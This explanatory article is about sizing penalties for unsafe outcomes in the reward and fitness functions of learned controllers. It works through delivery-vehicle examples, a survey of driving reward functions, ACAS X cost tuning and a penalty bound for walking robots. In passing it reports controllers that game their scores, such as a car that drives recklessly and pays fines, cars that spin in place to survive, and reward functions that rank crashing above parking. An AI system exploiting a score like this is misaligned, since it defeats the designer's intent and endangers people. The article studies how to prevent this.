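# Reward and fitness functions that penalise unsafe outcomes in learned controllers

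## How a learned controller is scored

A learned controller is a rule for choosing a machine's next action from what the machine observes. A computer finds the rule by trial and error, instead of an engineer writing it. The rule is usually a neural network, and researchers often call it a policy. Learned controllers steer simulated cars, keep drones apart and make legged robots walk. Researchers usually train them in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

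A training program improves a controller by using a number that rates its behaviour. This number comes from a reward function in reinforcement learning and from a fitness function in evolutionary methods. To discourage unsafe behaviour, designers usually add a term that lowers the number when, for example, a car hits something or a robot falls over. The size and timing of that term strongly affect whether training produces a safe controller, a reckless one or one that never moves.

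This single number has to reflect everything the designer cares about. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) list some of what a driving score might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. Someone has to measure each of these and combine them. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

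### States, episodes and returns

At each time step, the controller receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The simulator then advances one step, and the cycle repeats. *Reactive Collision Avoidance using Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Eraqi, Emad Eldin and Moustafa, 2016) describes an evolved car controller whose input is a set of distance readings from one forward-facing rangefinder and whose output is a pair of steering forces, left and right.

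An episode is one complete run. It ends when time runs out or when the machine reaches a terminal state, after which it can earn no further reward. Arriving at the destination and crashing can both be terminal states. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) define a set of "error states", all of them terminal, and allow a separate set of terminal states that are not errors. From here on, an unsafe outcome means entering an error state. The designer decides which states count as error states.

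The reward is the number that the controller earns at a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Every reward counts in full when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so a deduction of 100 for a crash 100 steps ahead counts as only about 37 when the controller chooses its current action. Knox and colleagues assume no discounting for driving tasks that break naturally into episodes, and the formulas below also use γ = 1.

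A scenario is one starting situation together with the conditions of the run. In *Adaptive Genomic Evolution of Neural Network Topologies (AGENT) for State-to-Action Mapping*, Behjat, Chidambaran and Chowdhury (2019) trained on 50 scenarios in which two drones were on a collision course. Five numbers describing the aircraft's positions and headings completely defined each scenario. By contrast, the obstacle courses in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, are rearranged at random at the start of every episode, so that a controller cannot succeed by memorising one route.

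### Reward for steps, fitness for runs

Reinforcement learning uses the reward at each step. A typical algorithm estimates the return still to come from each state. It makes an action more likely in similar states if the action leads to more return than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. A crash penalty therefore applies at a particular step, and it first lowers the estimates for the states just before the crash. Over many episodes, the lower estimates spread back to earlier states, where the controller could still have braked.

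Evolutionary methods score whole runs. Eraqi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, one of the older forms. Each generation holds 200 candidates, each a list of all the weights in a neural network. The simulator runs each candidate until its first collision, and the number of time steps it survives is its fitness. The algorithm does not identify which turn of the wheel led to the crash. It picks parents through tournaments among ten candidates, in which fitter ones win. It then splices the parents' weight lists together, changes some weights at random, and replaces the old generation with the children.

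Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that keeps a single current controller instead of a crowd. Write θ for its weights. In each generation the algorithm

1. draws n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ and forms n slightly altered controllers, θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the alterations;
2. runs each altered controller for an episode and records its return Fᵢ;
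3. moves θ by α/(nσ) × ΣFᵢεᵢ, where α is a step size.

The sum in the last step weights each alteration by its return, so θ moves towards the alterations with higher returns. The calculation uses only one number from each episode, the return.

That is an advantage when actions have consequences much later. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in the usual reinforcement-learning update (the policy gradient) grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, whereas the noise in their evolution strategy's update does not depend on episode length. Their method also needs no discounting. However, it needs more data. To match an established reinforcement-learning method on most of a set of Atari games, it used between three and ten times as many frames of play. Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, identify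 the same weakness and add that entire episodes must be run to get any fitness value, which is a further drawback.

In reinforcement learning, a penalty for an accident carries information about when things went wrong, whereas in an evolutionary method it only lowers the candidate's total score. A candidate that drove very well for 900 steps and then hit a wall may therefore get the same total as one that drove slowly throughout. Some evolutionary methods keep only the ranking of the totals, so the size of a penalty matters only if it changes that ranking.

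The two families can overlap, though, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm that receives a single reward at the end gets little more information than an evolutionary one. In *Learning Robot Swarm Tactics over Complex Adversarial Environments*, Behjat, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) trained controllers for swarms of ground robots and drones searching a city district for a target, with hostile units in the way. They found it hard to design sensible rewards for the middle of a mission, so they gave a reward only at the end, and they tried both an evolutionary method and a reinforcement-learning one.

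### Fitness as an average

A single run says little about a controller. In one standard test problem, where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, the starting position is random, and Behjat, Chidambaran and Chowdhury warn that some candidates may collect a good reward merely because they began in a favourable spot. The usual remedy is to run each candidate in several scenarios and take the mean. Lorenc and Neruda define fitness in just this way, as the mean return over several episodes:

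F = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

The designer wants to know the expected return, which is the average over every possible scenario, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can observe this directly, but Knox and colleagues note that the mean over n sampled runs is an unbiased estimate of it. F is therefore right on average, but it can be wrong for any one candidate, and often will be when accidents happen once in a few hundred runs.

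Averaging also guards against controllers that have learned only one situation. Eraqi and colleagues evolved cars against four patterns of surrounding traffic, then tested each car on all four. The car trained on the first pattern survived 2,115 time steps on that pattern but between 432 and 558 on the other three. A fitness function that averaged over all four would have ranked that car well below one that coped moderately with every pattern. They also found that they had to restart the entire simulation for each candidate, rather than just return the car to the road, because otherwise a good candidate could start boxed in by traffic and score poorly.

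The AGENT study used a variation on the plain mean. A candidate had to reach a reward threshold in one scenario before it could attempt the next, and its fitness was the sum of its returns divided by the total number of scenarios, including those it never reached. If a candidate passes three scenarios out of ten, its three returns are divided by ten. This penalises early failure when returns are positive. When they are negative, as in tasks that subtract a point for every step, failing early can improve a candidate's score because the scenarios it never reaches count as zero.

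### The basic score

Suppose that a run ends at once if something unsafe happens. Call the sum of the task rewards in the run T. These are the points for doing the job, such as making progress or arriving. Let X be 1 if the run ends in an unsafe outcome and 0 if it does not, and let C be the penalty. The return of the run is then T − C × X. Averaging over all scenarios gives

**score = R − C × p**

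where R is the expected task return, counting failed runs along with the rest, and p is the probability that a run ends in an unsafe outcome.

Geibel and Wysotzki prove the step from X to p. They assign a cost of 1 to ending in an error state and 0 to everything else. An error state ends the episode, so each episode's total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average total is the probability of ending in an error state. The proof needs a discount factor of 1 on the cost. With a smaller factor, a late crash would count for less than an early one, and the average would be below the true probability. Their algorithm combines the two parts as ξ × R − p, where ξ is the weight on the task. Dividing by ξ gives the formula above, with C = 1/ξ.

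If an accident does not end the run, the probability of an accident, p, must be replaced by the expected number of accidents per run. This applies to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a public set of obstacle courses by Ray and colleagues. The robot incurs a cost each time it does something unsafe, and the researchers add up the costs over the episode.

The formula can give the same score to controllers with different accident rates. With C = 100, a controller that earns 5 and never has an accident scores 5, and so does one that earns 10 and has an accident in 5% of its runs. Geibel and Wysotzki object to plain penalties on roughly these grounds, because a large negative reward will generally steer the controller away from error states, but the designer still doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. R and p are therefore worth recording separately, even when training uses only their combination.

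### Reckless controllers and idle ones

Ray and colleagues point out that a controller learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty in the score is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe.

OpenAI illustrates the reckless case with a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough compared with the fine, the best policy may be to drive recklessly and pay the fines. OpenAI's researchers report that they had already seen this happen in training. The controller is working correctly in such a case, because it has found the behaviour that the formula rates highest.

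A machine that does nothing earns no task reward and, in most simulators, causes no accidents, so its score is 0 − C × 0 = 0 for any penalty C. Raising C lowers the score of every controller that takes any risk but does not change the idle machine's score.

Eraqi and colleagues encountered a problem similar to the idle controller. Their fitness function rewarded only survival, and their cars moved at a fixed speed, so the cars could not park. In moving traffic, the evolving car learned to rotate around itself, which kept it safely out of the other vehicles' way but was useless for getting anywhere. The researchers then changed the simulator to detect the spinning and give any candidate that did it a fitness of zero, after which the car learned to avoid the other vehicles properly.

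### Four controllers

The example below is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. A small delivery vehicle earns one point for each parcel it drops off during a run. A collision is the unsafe outcome, and it ends the run. Four controllers are available for comparison:

| Controller | Expected task return (R) | Probability of an unsafe outcome (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 8 | 0.5% |
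| Fast | 10 | 5% |
| Novice, early in training | 2 | 50% |

Most people would want the careful controller, because it makes four-fifths as many deliveries as the fast one with a tenth as many collisions. The fast controller ranks first when there is no penalty, and the parked controller ranks first when the penalty is large enough, so the careful controller can rank first only for some range of penalties in between.

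The table includes the novice because a controller that starts from random weights is likely to spend some time driving badly and hitting things before it becomes careful. Nobody would choose to deploy the novice, but the score applies during this period too. A vehicle that so far delivers only two parcels and crashes half the time is therefore already being compared by score with one that stays parked.

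## What the size of a penalty says about acceptable risk

A designer who subtracts C points for each collision has put a price on collisions, and the price implies a collision rate that the designer will accept. The delivery vehicle from the previous section shows this with small numbers. Each controller scores R − C × p, so the controllers that collide most lose most as C rises:

| Controller | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 2,000 |
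|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 7.95 | 7.5 | 3 | −2 |
| Fast | 9.5 | 5 | −40 | −90 |
| Novice | −3 | −48 | −498 | −998 |

The fast and careful controllers tie when

10 − 0.05C = 8 − 0.005C

which gives C = 2/0.045, or about 44. The careful controller ties with the parked one when 8 − 0.005C = 0, at C = 1,600. The fast controller therefore scores best below about 44, the careful one from there to 1,600, and the parked one above that. The novice never comes first.

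The boundary at 44 is the number of extra parcels the fast vehicle delivers for each extra collision. It delivers two more parcels per run than the careful vehicle, and its collision rate is 4.5 percentage points higher. A designer who sets C = 30 accepts that trade, whether or not they intended to. In general, a penalty of C allows up to 1/C of extra collision probability per extra parcel, which is 3.3 percentage points at C = 30 and one point at C = 100.

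Any penalty between 44 and 1,600 gives the careful controller the highest score, but penalties within that range imply very different attitudes to risk. With C = 100, a vehicle that delivers eight parcels outscores a parked one as long as it collides in fewer than 8% of its runs. With C = 1,000, the limit is 0.8%. A designer who would accept only one collision in a thousand runs for the same eight parcels needs C = 8,000. At that penalty the parked vehicle outscores the careful one, correctly, because none of the moving controllers meets the designer's standard.

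### The indifference point

The indifference point is the failure rate at which acting and doing nothing score equally. Knox and colleagues derive it from an axiom of utility theory, the mathematical theory of choice under risk. Under this axiom, if three outcomes are ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is as good as the middle one. For a vehicle, the worst outcome is crashing, the middle one is staying idle and the best is completing the trip.

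Write G with a subscript for the return from each outcome, and p₀ for the failure rate at the indifference point. Then

G_idle = (1 − p₀) × G_success + p₀ × G_crash

and rearranging gives

**p₀ = (G_success − G_idle) / (G_success − G_crash)**

The numerator is the return from a successful trip minus the return from idling. The denominator is the return from a successful trip minus the return from a crash. Knox and colleagues write the equation using the probability of success, so their probabilities are one minus these. In their illustration, a crash returns −10, idling −5 and success 10, so p₀ is 15/20. Driving has a higher expected return than idling as long as fewer than three in four trips end in a crash.

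The delivery example is the same calculation, except that R already averages the task reward over successful and failed runs.

The return for idling is often below zero. Many driving scores subtract a little at every time step to discourage dawdling, so a parked car keeps losing points until time runs out. This raises the tolerated failure rate even though the collision penalty hasn't changed. If a crash returns more than idling does, p₀ is above 1, and driving outscores parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

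A designer can also use the formula to calculate the penalty from an acceptable failure rate, p₀. If idling returns 0, a successful trip returns S, and p₀ is small, the penalty has to be roughly S/p₀. For example, if a successful trip earns one point and the acceptable rate is one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 100,000 points.

### Kilometres per collision

A 1% failure rate means one thing on a 20-metre turn and another on a 20-kilometre commute. Knox and colleagues therefore convert the indifference point into a distance:

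distance per collision = ((1 − p₀)/p₀ + ½) × length of a trip

The fraction is the number of completed trips for each failed one. The half comes from assuming that the crash happens halfway along the route. In the illustration above, with a trip of 1 km, the vehicle completes one trip for every three crashes and drives half a kilometre on each failed trip, so it averages 0.83 km per collision.

The conversion is simplest for a score that consists only of one point per metre, minus C for a crash. On a route of L metres, success scores L, a crash halfway scores L/2 − C, and idling scores 0. The indifference point is L/(L/2 + C). Substituting this into the distance formula cancels L and leaves C metres, so the penalty in points equals the tolerated distance per collision in metres. A penalty of 10,000 points corresponds to accepting one collision every 10 km, however long the route is.

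Published reward functions are more complicated, so Knox and colleagues had to make further assumptions to estimate the three returns. They left out discounting, although nearly all the researchers had used it in training. They also assumed that, until the crash, the drive incurred no avoidable penalties and the positive terms were as high as the task allowed. When they couldn't work out a route's length, they assumed it was 1 km. They expect other reasonable choices to leave the qualitative results unchanged, and the margins in the next part mostly support this.

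### Nineteen papers on learned driving

The survey by Knox and colleagues covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It includes every one they could find in the top robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues specialising in autonomous driving. They chose ten for close examination, arbitrarily by their own account, and asked the researchers for details missing from the publications. They then applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

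| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards hint at how to drive, with no guarantee that the best controller stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used such hints and 2 arguably did; none of the 8 among the ten close cases discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | The score ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 testable functions ranked a crash above parking |
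| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more failures than people would | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained controllers show bad behaviour that earns reward | Nothing catastrophic; one mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something that matters is absent from the score | All 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained controller looks right | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
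| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

A typical shaping term rewards a car for keeping to the centre of its lane. Later sections cover the theory of such terms, and loopholes. A score with both a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty is redundant, since it counts damage to the car twice. The fifth and seventh checks involve judgement, because what counts as missing depends on what one thinks a driving score should contain. Knox and colleagues call that exercise highly subjective.

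Only the second and third checks bear on the size of penalties. They apply to only nine of the ten functions, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the remaining task. The second check compares a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine functions gave the drive that crashed the higher return.

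When a collision penalty is too small to deter crashes, the cause is usually that the function gives points for progress or speed at every step, which add up to hundreds or thousands over a trip, while the penalty applies only once. The reward function introduced with CARLA, a driving simulator that many later projects have used, gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a collision that wrecked the car completely, the equivalent of losing two hundredths of a millimetre of progress. CIRL, a controller trained in the same simulator, had much larger penalties, with 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for each tenth of a second in the oncoming lane. But it also earned a point for each km/h of speed at every step. A car that crashes after a second in the oncoming lane loses 1,100 points, which it can earn back in under two seconds of driving at 60 km/h.

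Two functions ranked the crash below parking. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections, paying 1 point for getting across, subtracting 10 for a collision and subtracting 0.01 for every fifth of a second. LeTS-Drive, a controller for moving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 at every tenth of a second and at least 500 for a collision, with more at higher speeds. The returns for these four functions are:

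| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Failure rate at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: always favours driving |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: always favours driving |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

(The article prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash. This looks like a slip, since the penalty it states gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the indifference point it reports.)

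The penalty for idling can greatly affect the tolerated failure rate. For the intersection car, scoring a parked car 0 instead of −1 would cut the rate by more than half, to 7.3%, with the collision penalty still at 10. In LeTS-Drive, even a successful trip has a negative return, and driving scores better than parking only because a parked car is assumed to be penalised for a full 120 seconds.

Knox and colleagues used the estimated crash rate of a drunk US teenager as a human benchmark. They took police-reported collisions per kilometre among drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the worst record, and multiplied the rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The intersection function breaks even at 0.11 km per collision and LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km. LeTS-Drive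 still ranks driving above parking for a controller that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

By that comparison, the teenager drives very roughly 2,000 km per collision. The intersection function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to require the same distance per collision, with everything else unchanged.

This comparison is crude, because police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator counts, and a crowded 40-metre map is nothing like average American driving. These differences could account for a factor of ten, perhaps more, but I would not expect them to account for a factor of 2,000. One of the seven functions that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say people shouldn't judge by road standards, so six out of eight is a fairer count for road driving.

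Controllers trained on these functions did not necessarily crash every kilometre, because a crash still forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip. Under the CARLA function, a controller that always arrives scores about twice as much as one that always crashes halfway. But the function gives no sensible way to decide how much progress is worth a given risk, or when the car would do better to stay where it is.

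### Whether strict penalties would stop learning

One argument for lenient penalties is that they are necessary for training, because a controller that still drives badly may learn never to move if penalties are heavy. The novice delivery controller outscores the parked one only when the penalty C is below 4, but the careful controller ranks first only when C is at least 44.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think researchers should solve it through the training method. A researcher can start from a controller that already drives tolerably, or use a temporary penalty that rises to its true value as the controller improves. The true reward describes the task, and what counts as acceptable driving doesn't depend on how good the current controller is. I think they are right in principle, though their survey contains no experiment showing that a controller can learn well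 from a penalty strict enough to pass the third check. They list this as future work.

### Driving rewards since the survey

More recent work has changed how researchers build driving rewards, but there is less sign that it has changed how they choose the collision penalty. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and find that the safety term is still commonly a single penalty at the moment of collision, and that most researchers set the reward weights from expert knowledge and adjust them by hand. They also describe how a car may hit a stationary obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the collision penalty.

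Abouelazm and colleagues' own reward function scales its terms to a common range, which makes the weights easier to compare, and adds a term for risky driving before any contact. At simulated intersections without traffic signals, it reduced collisions by an average of 21% compared with other reward functions. It also drops the penalty for running out of time, which removes one of the distortions described above. But the terminal rewards are at most 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision at top speed. With 0 for a parked car, those terms alone put the indifference point at a 50% failure rate. Multiplying all the terminal rewards by a common weight, which Abouelazm and colleagues tuned empirically, does not change that figure. The rewards for progress and penalties for risk at each step would raise or lower it, depending on the route.

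The form of reward that caused trouble in the survey is still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance and speed at every step, penalises straying from the lane centre, and subtracts a fixed amount for a crash. The size of these terms and the length of the route determine whether a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares controllers trained on a simple and a complex reward for the same driving task, with collision coefficients of 0.5 and 3.0, a sixfold difference.

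*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues the reward terms that researchers have used in CARLA, including a small bonus for each time step without a collision. A parked car collects that bonus for as long as the episode lasts, so the bonus encourages idling, which a time penalty discourages.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes CaRL, another approach, which removes most of the separate terms and many hand-set weights. It mainly rewards the share of the route completed, and responds to infractions by ending the episode or multiplying the reward by a penalty factor. However, if the reward for progress is never negative and the factor lies between 0 and 1, no crash can score less than 0, which is what a parked car gets. A controller trained on this score can still learn to crash less,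 but it can't learn that a trip is too dangerous to begin. That may be acceptable in a simulator where every episode requires a drive, but it is much less so in a car that could refuse to set out in a snowstorm.

The same survey covers AutoReward, in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on the results of training. This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn about in their seventh check. They point out that nearly all of their other checks apply to a reward function however it was written, so a designer could calculate an indifference point for one written by a language model as easily as for any other.

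### Setting the weights from outside

One way to choose a penalty deliberately is to express everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. Government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a trip is worth $20 to the people involved, and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, the indifference point is about 1.7 fatal crashes per million trips. People will dispute both numbers, but they can do so without knowing anything about the training algorithm.

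In one aviation case, engineers tuned the weights against measures they had set out separately. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its designers had to weigh near collisions against unnecessary alerts, because constant warnings would disrupt air traffic and lose the pilots' trust.

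ACAS X assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, there are also costs for

- issuing an alert, with a higher cost the further the advised rate of climb or descent is from the current one;
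- strengthening an alert that the pilots have already received;
- reversing an alert, for example from "climb" to "descend".

Ending an alert earns a small reward, which discourages needlessly long ones. The ratio of these costs works like an indifference point. In the simplest case, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than the cost of the alert divided by the cost of the near collision. If the near collision cost 1,000 times as much, for instance, the alert would have to prevent at least one near collision for every 1,000 times that pilots received it. (The figure of 1,000 is only for illustration.)

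A computer calculated the logic of ACAS X by dynamic programming, rather than learning it by trial and error. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method step by step. The calculation starts at the moment of potential collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards. For each earlier state, it adds the penalty for each possible advisory to the average penalty of the states that might follow, weighted by their probability, and keeps the advisory with the lowest total. A realistic model may need as many as 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table that the aircraft consults once a second.

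The objection to strict penalties therefore doesn't apply here, because there is no clumsy early controller whose learning a large collision cost could hinder. The engineers could also change a cost and see the best logic for the new costs almost at once, so when the system behaved badly, they could look for the cause in the costs or the model of the airspace. In reinforcement learning, the same behaviour might only mean that training hadn't finished.

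Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round they measured the risk of near collisions in millions of simulated encounters, then replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters to count alerts, reversals and other disruptions. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The early versions of ACAS X were safer than TCAS but in some ways much more annoying. The first reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and effectively banned further reversals by making their penalty infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. The first three versions also gave more orders to climb or descend than TCAS, though fewer alerts overall. The engineers then raised the general penalty for alerting and added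 the penalty for large changes in vertical speed, and the final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

With TCAS, the risk of a near collision was 3.60% of the risk with no system. With the final version of ACAS X it was 1.48%, which is 59% lower than with TCAS. Holland and colleagues give the fall in total alerts as 59% in their summary and 50% in one passage of the text. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a later comparison on recorded encounters, in which alerts fell by 52%, from 252,656 to 121,267. However, ACAS X strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS did. It tends to begin with the mildest safe advice and strengthen it only if the aircraft keep closing.

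The engineers also tuned these costs by trial and error. They used the same recorded encounters to guide the tuning and to report the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to those encounters. But they had measures of success that didn't depend on the costs and a system already in service to beat, which the driving papers lacked. Tuning the costs couldn't make up for what the model left out. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model used to calculate the logic didn't represent those approaches. The engineers later calculated a separate table for them.

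## The smallest penalty that makes the best controller a safe one

The range of penalties that favoured the careful delivery vehicle, about 44 to 1,600, was easy to calculate because the table listed only four controllers and their accident rates. A designer about to train a neural network has no such list, because training could produce any of an enormous number of controllers.

A designer can calculate a penalty from the worst case by comparing the most task reward that unsafe behaviour could gain with the least harm it could add. If the penalty for that harm outweighs that gain, the penalty outweighs the gain for every controller, so the highest-scoring controller must be safe. Researchers have derived several such bounds under different assumptions about chance, and the choice of assumptions matters a great deal.

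### Too late to brake

A car may become unable to avoid hitting a pedestrian well before the collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if the machine has not yet failed but every possible sequence of actions from that state leads to a failure. The engineer has to list the failures, such as contact with a pedestrian, but not the irrecoverable states, since listing those would require knowing exactly how the machine moves.

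Thomas and colleagues assume that once the machine enters an irrecoverable state, it will fail within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever it does. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it takes to brake to a halt. A car braking from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared stops in about two seconds, so H is about 20 if the controller acts ten times a second.

They also assume that the world is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Every action is then either safe, leading to a state from which the machine can avoid failure forever, or unsafe, leading to a failure or an irrecoverable state.

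### Deriving the bound

Suppose a machine that fails stays in the failed state forever and loses c points at every step. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest task rewards it can earn in one step, and let γ be the discount factor.

An unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. At best, the controller earns r_max on each of those steps and then pays c forever, which gives a return of

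[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − c × γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the controller can avoid failure forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, for a return of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to score higher if the first of these returns is below the second, and rearranging gives

**c > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max**

Paying c forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), so a single penalty of C = c/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure has the same effect. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound comes to:

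| Steps from irrecoverable state to failure (H) | Cost per step (c) | Equivalent single penalty (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 0.223 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The first row can be checked by hand. An unsafe action can earn at most 9.56 points over ten steps, after discounting. The penalty arrives ten steps later, when discounting has reduced it to 90.4% of its full size, so the smallest penalty that makes the best controller safe is 9.56/0.904, or 10.6.

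The bound grows exponentially with H because each step of delay discounts the penalty further. A drone that has flown too far to get home on its battery might stay in the air for another ten minutes, so at ten steps per second H is 6,000. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then about 10²⁸, which is too large to be useful. With γ = 0.9999, it is about 8,200. When failure takes many steps to arrive, the discount factor therefore matters more than the penalty.

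The bound depends on where the rewards lie as well as how far apart they are. If they run from −1 to 0, as in a task that subtracts a point for each wasted step, the single penalty for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6. The extra 100 points offset the losses a machine would avoid by failing, since one that survives and never finishes loses 100 points in total after discounting.

Any penalty above the bound is large enough, but a much smaller one may be enough too. A robot that can walk safely for 0.5 points a step has a return of 50, whereas one that falls within ten steps earns at most 9.56. The safe robot has the higher return here even without a penalty, because a robot earns nothing after it falls.

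*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses a similar comparison to derive a bound for a penalty proportional to the predicted risk at each step. Its proof requires every run that ends in an unsafe state to score below every safe run of the same length. H is the length of the whole run here, so the designer doesn't need to know how long a machine takes to fail once failure is unavoidable, but does need a reliable prediction of risk.

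### Tests on walking robots

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into a training program, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current controller for an episode and records what happens.
2. It retrains a set of neural networks that predict the robot's next state and reward.
3. It finds the smallest and largest rewards so far and recalculates the penalty from the formula.
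4. It starts from recorded states, uses the networks to simulate ten steps ahead, and improves the controller on a mixture of one-tenth real and nine-tenths simulated experience.

The simulated steps let the controller learn from falls that never happened in the main simulator. The researchers tried simulating five and ten steps ahead, found that ten worked slightly better, and used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 throughout.

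The researchers tested the program on four simulated robots, which earned reward for moving forward. For a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, the unsafe outcome was a fall. For a two-legged "cheetah", it was touching the ground with its head. The researchers removed the bonus that some of these tasks normally give for each step the robot stays up, because it would in effect have rewarded safety.

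Over five training runs per method, SMBPO roughly matched or exceeded the task reward of four established safety methods, with a fraction of the failures. Those four methods don't learn a model of the robot's movements, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. A fifth comparison, with the same program without the penalty, is more informative. That version learned about as fast as SMBPO but failed more often. In a separate test with hand-set values of c, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower gains in task reward.

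The robots still fell during training with the calculated penalty. The bound applies to the controller with the highest possible score, which a program that is still learning hasn't found yet. Thomas and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for learned predictions. It requires a set of predicted next states that always includes the true one, and evaluates each action using the worst state in the set. In practice they used the average prediction, because the worst one seemed to make the controller too cautious to explore, so their proof doesn't cover the program they tested.

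H was also partly a guess. If a falling humanoid takes longer than ten steps to hit the ground, the formula with H = 10 gives too small a penalty. With H = 100, the penalty would have been about 16 times as large.

### When the outcome is partly chance

In a deterministic world, the best safe controller never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty further does not change the controller's score, and the range of adequate penalties has a lower limit but no upper limit. For the delivery vehicle, the upper limit was 1,600, because even the careful controller had an accident in one run out of 200.

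Thomas and colleagues sketch, but do not test, an extension to environments where outcomes are partly random. They call an action p-irrecoverable if even the best behaviour afterwards fails with probability p or more. They then assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and look for a penalty that always favours actions below the threshold p.

The sketch appears to contain a contradiction. The penalty formula divides by qγᴴ − p, which must be positive, so q must be larger than p. But Thomas and colleagues note that q can't exceed p. With any discounting, no penalty satisfies both conditions.

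A penalty can guarantee in general that the best controller is safe only if there is some minimum difference in risk between the choices. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of failure, and one action fails 9.99% of the time and another 10.01%. Choosing the safer action avoids an accident in one run out of 5,000. If the riskier action earns one more point, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 points to put the safer one ahead. A smaller difference in risk would need a larger penalty.

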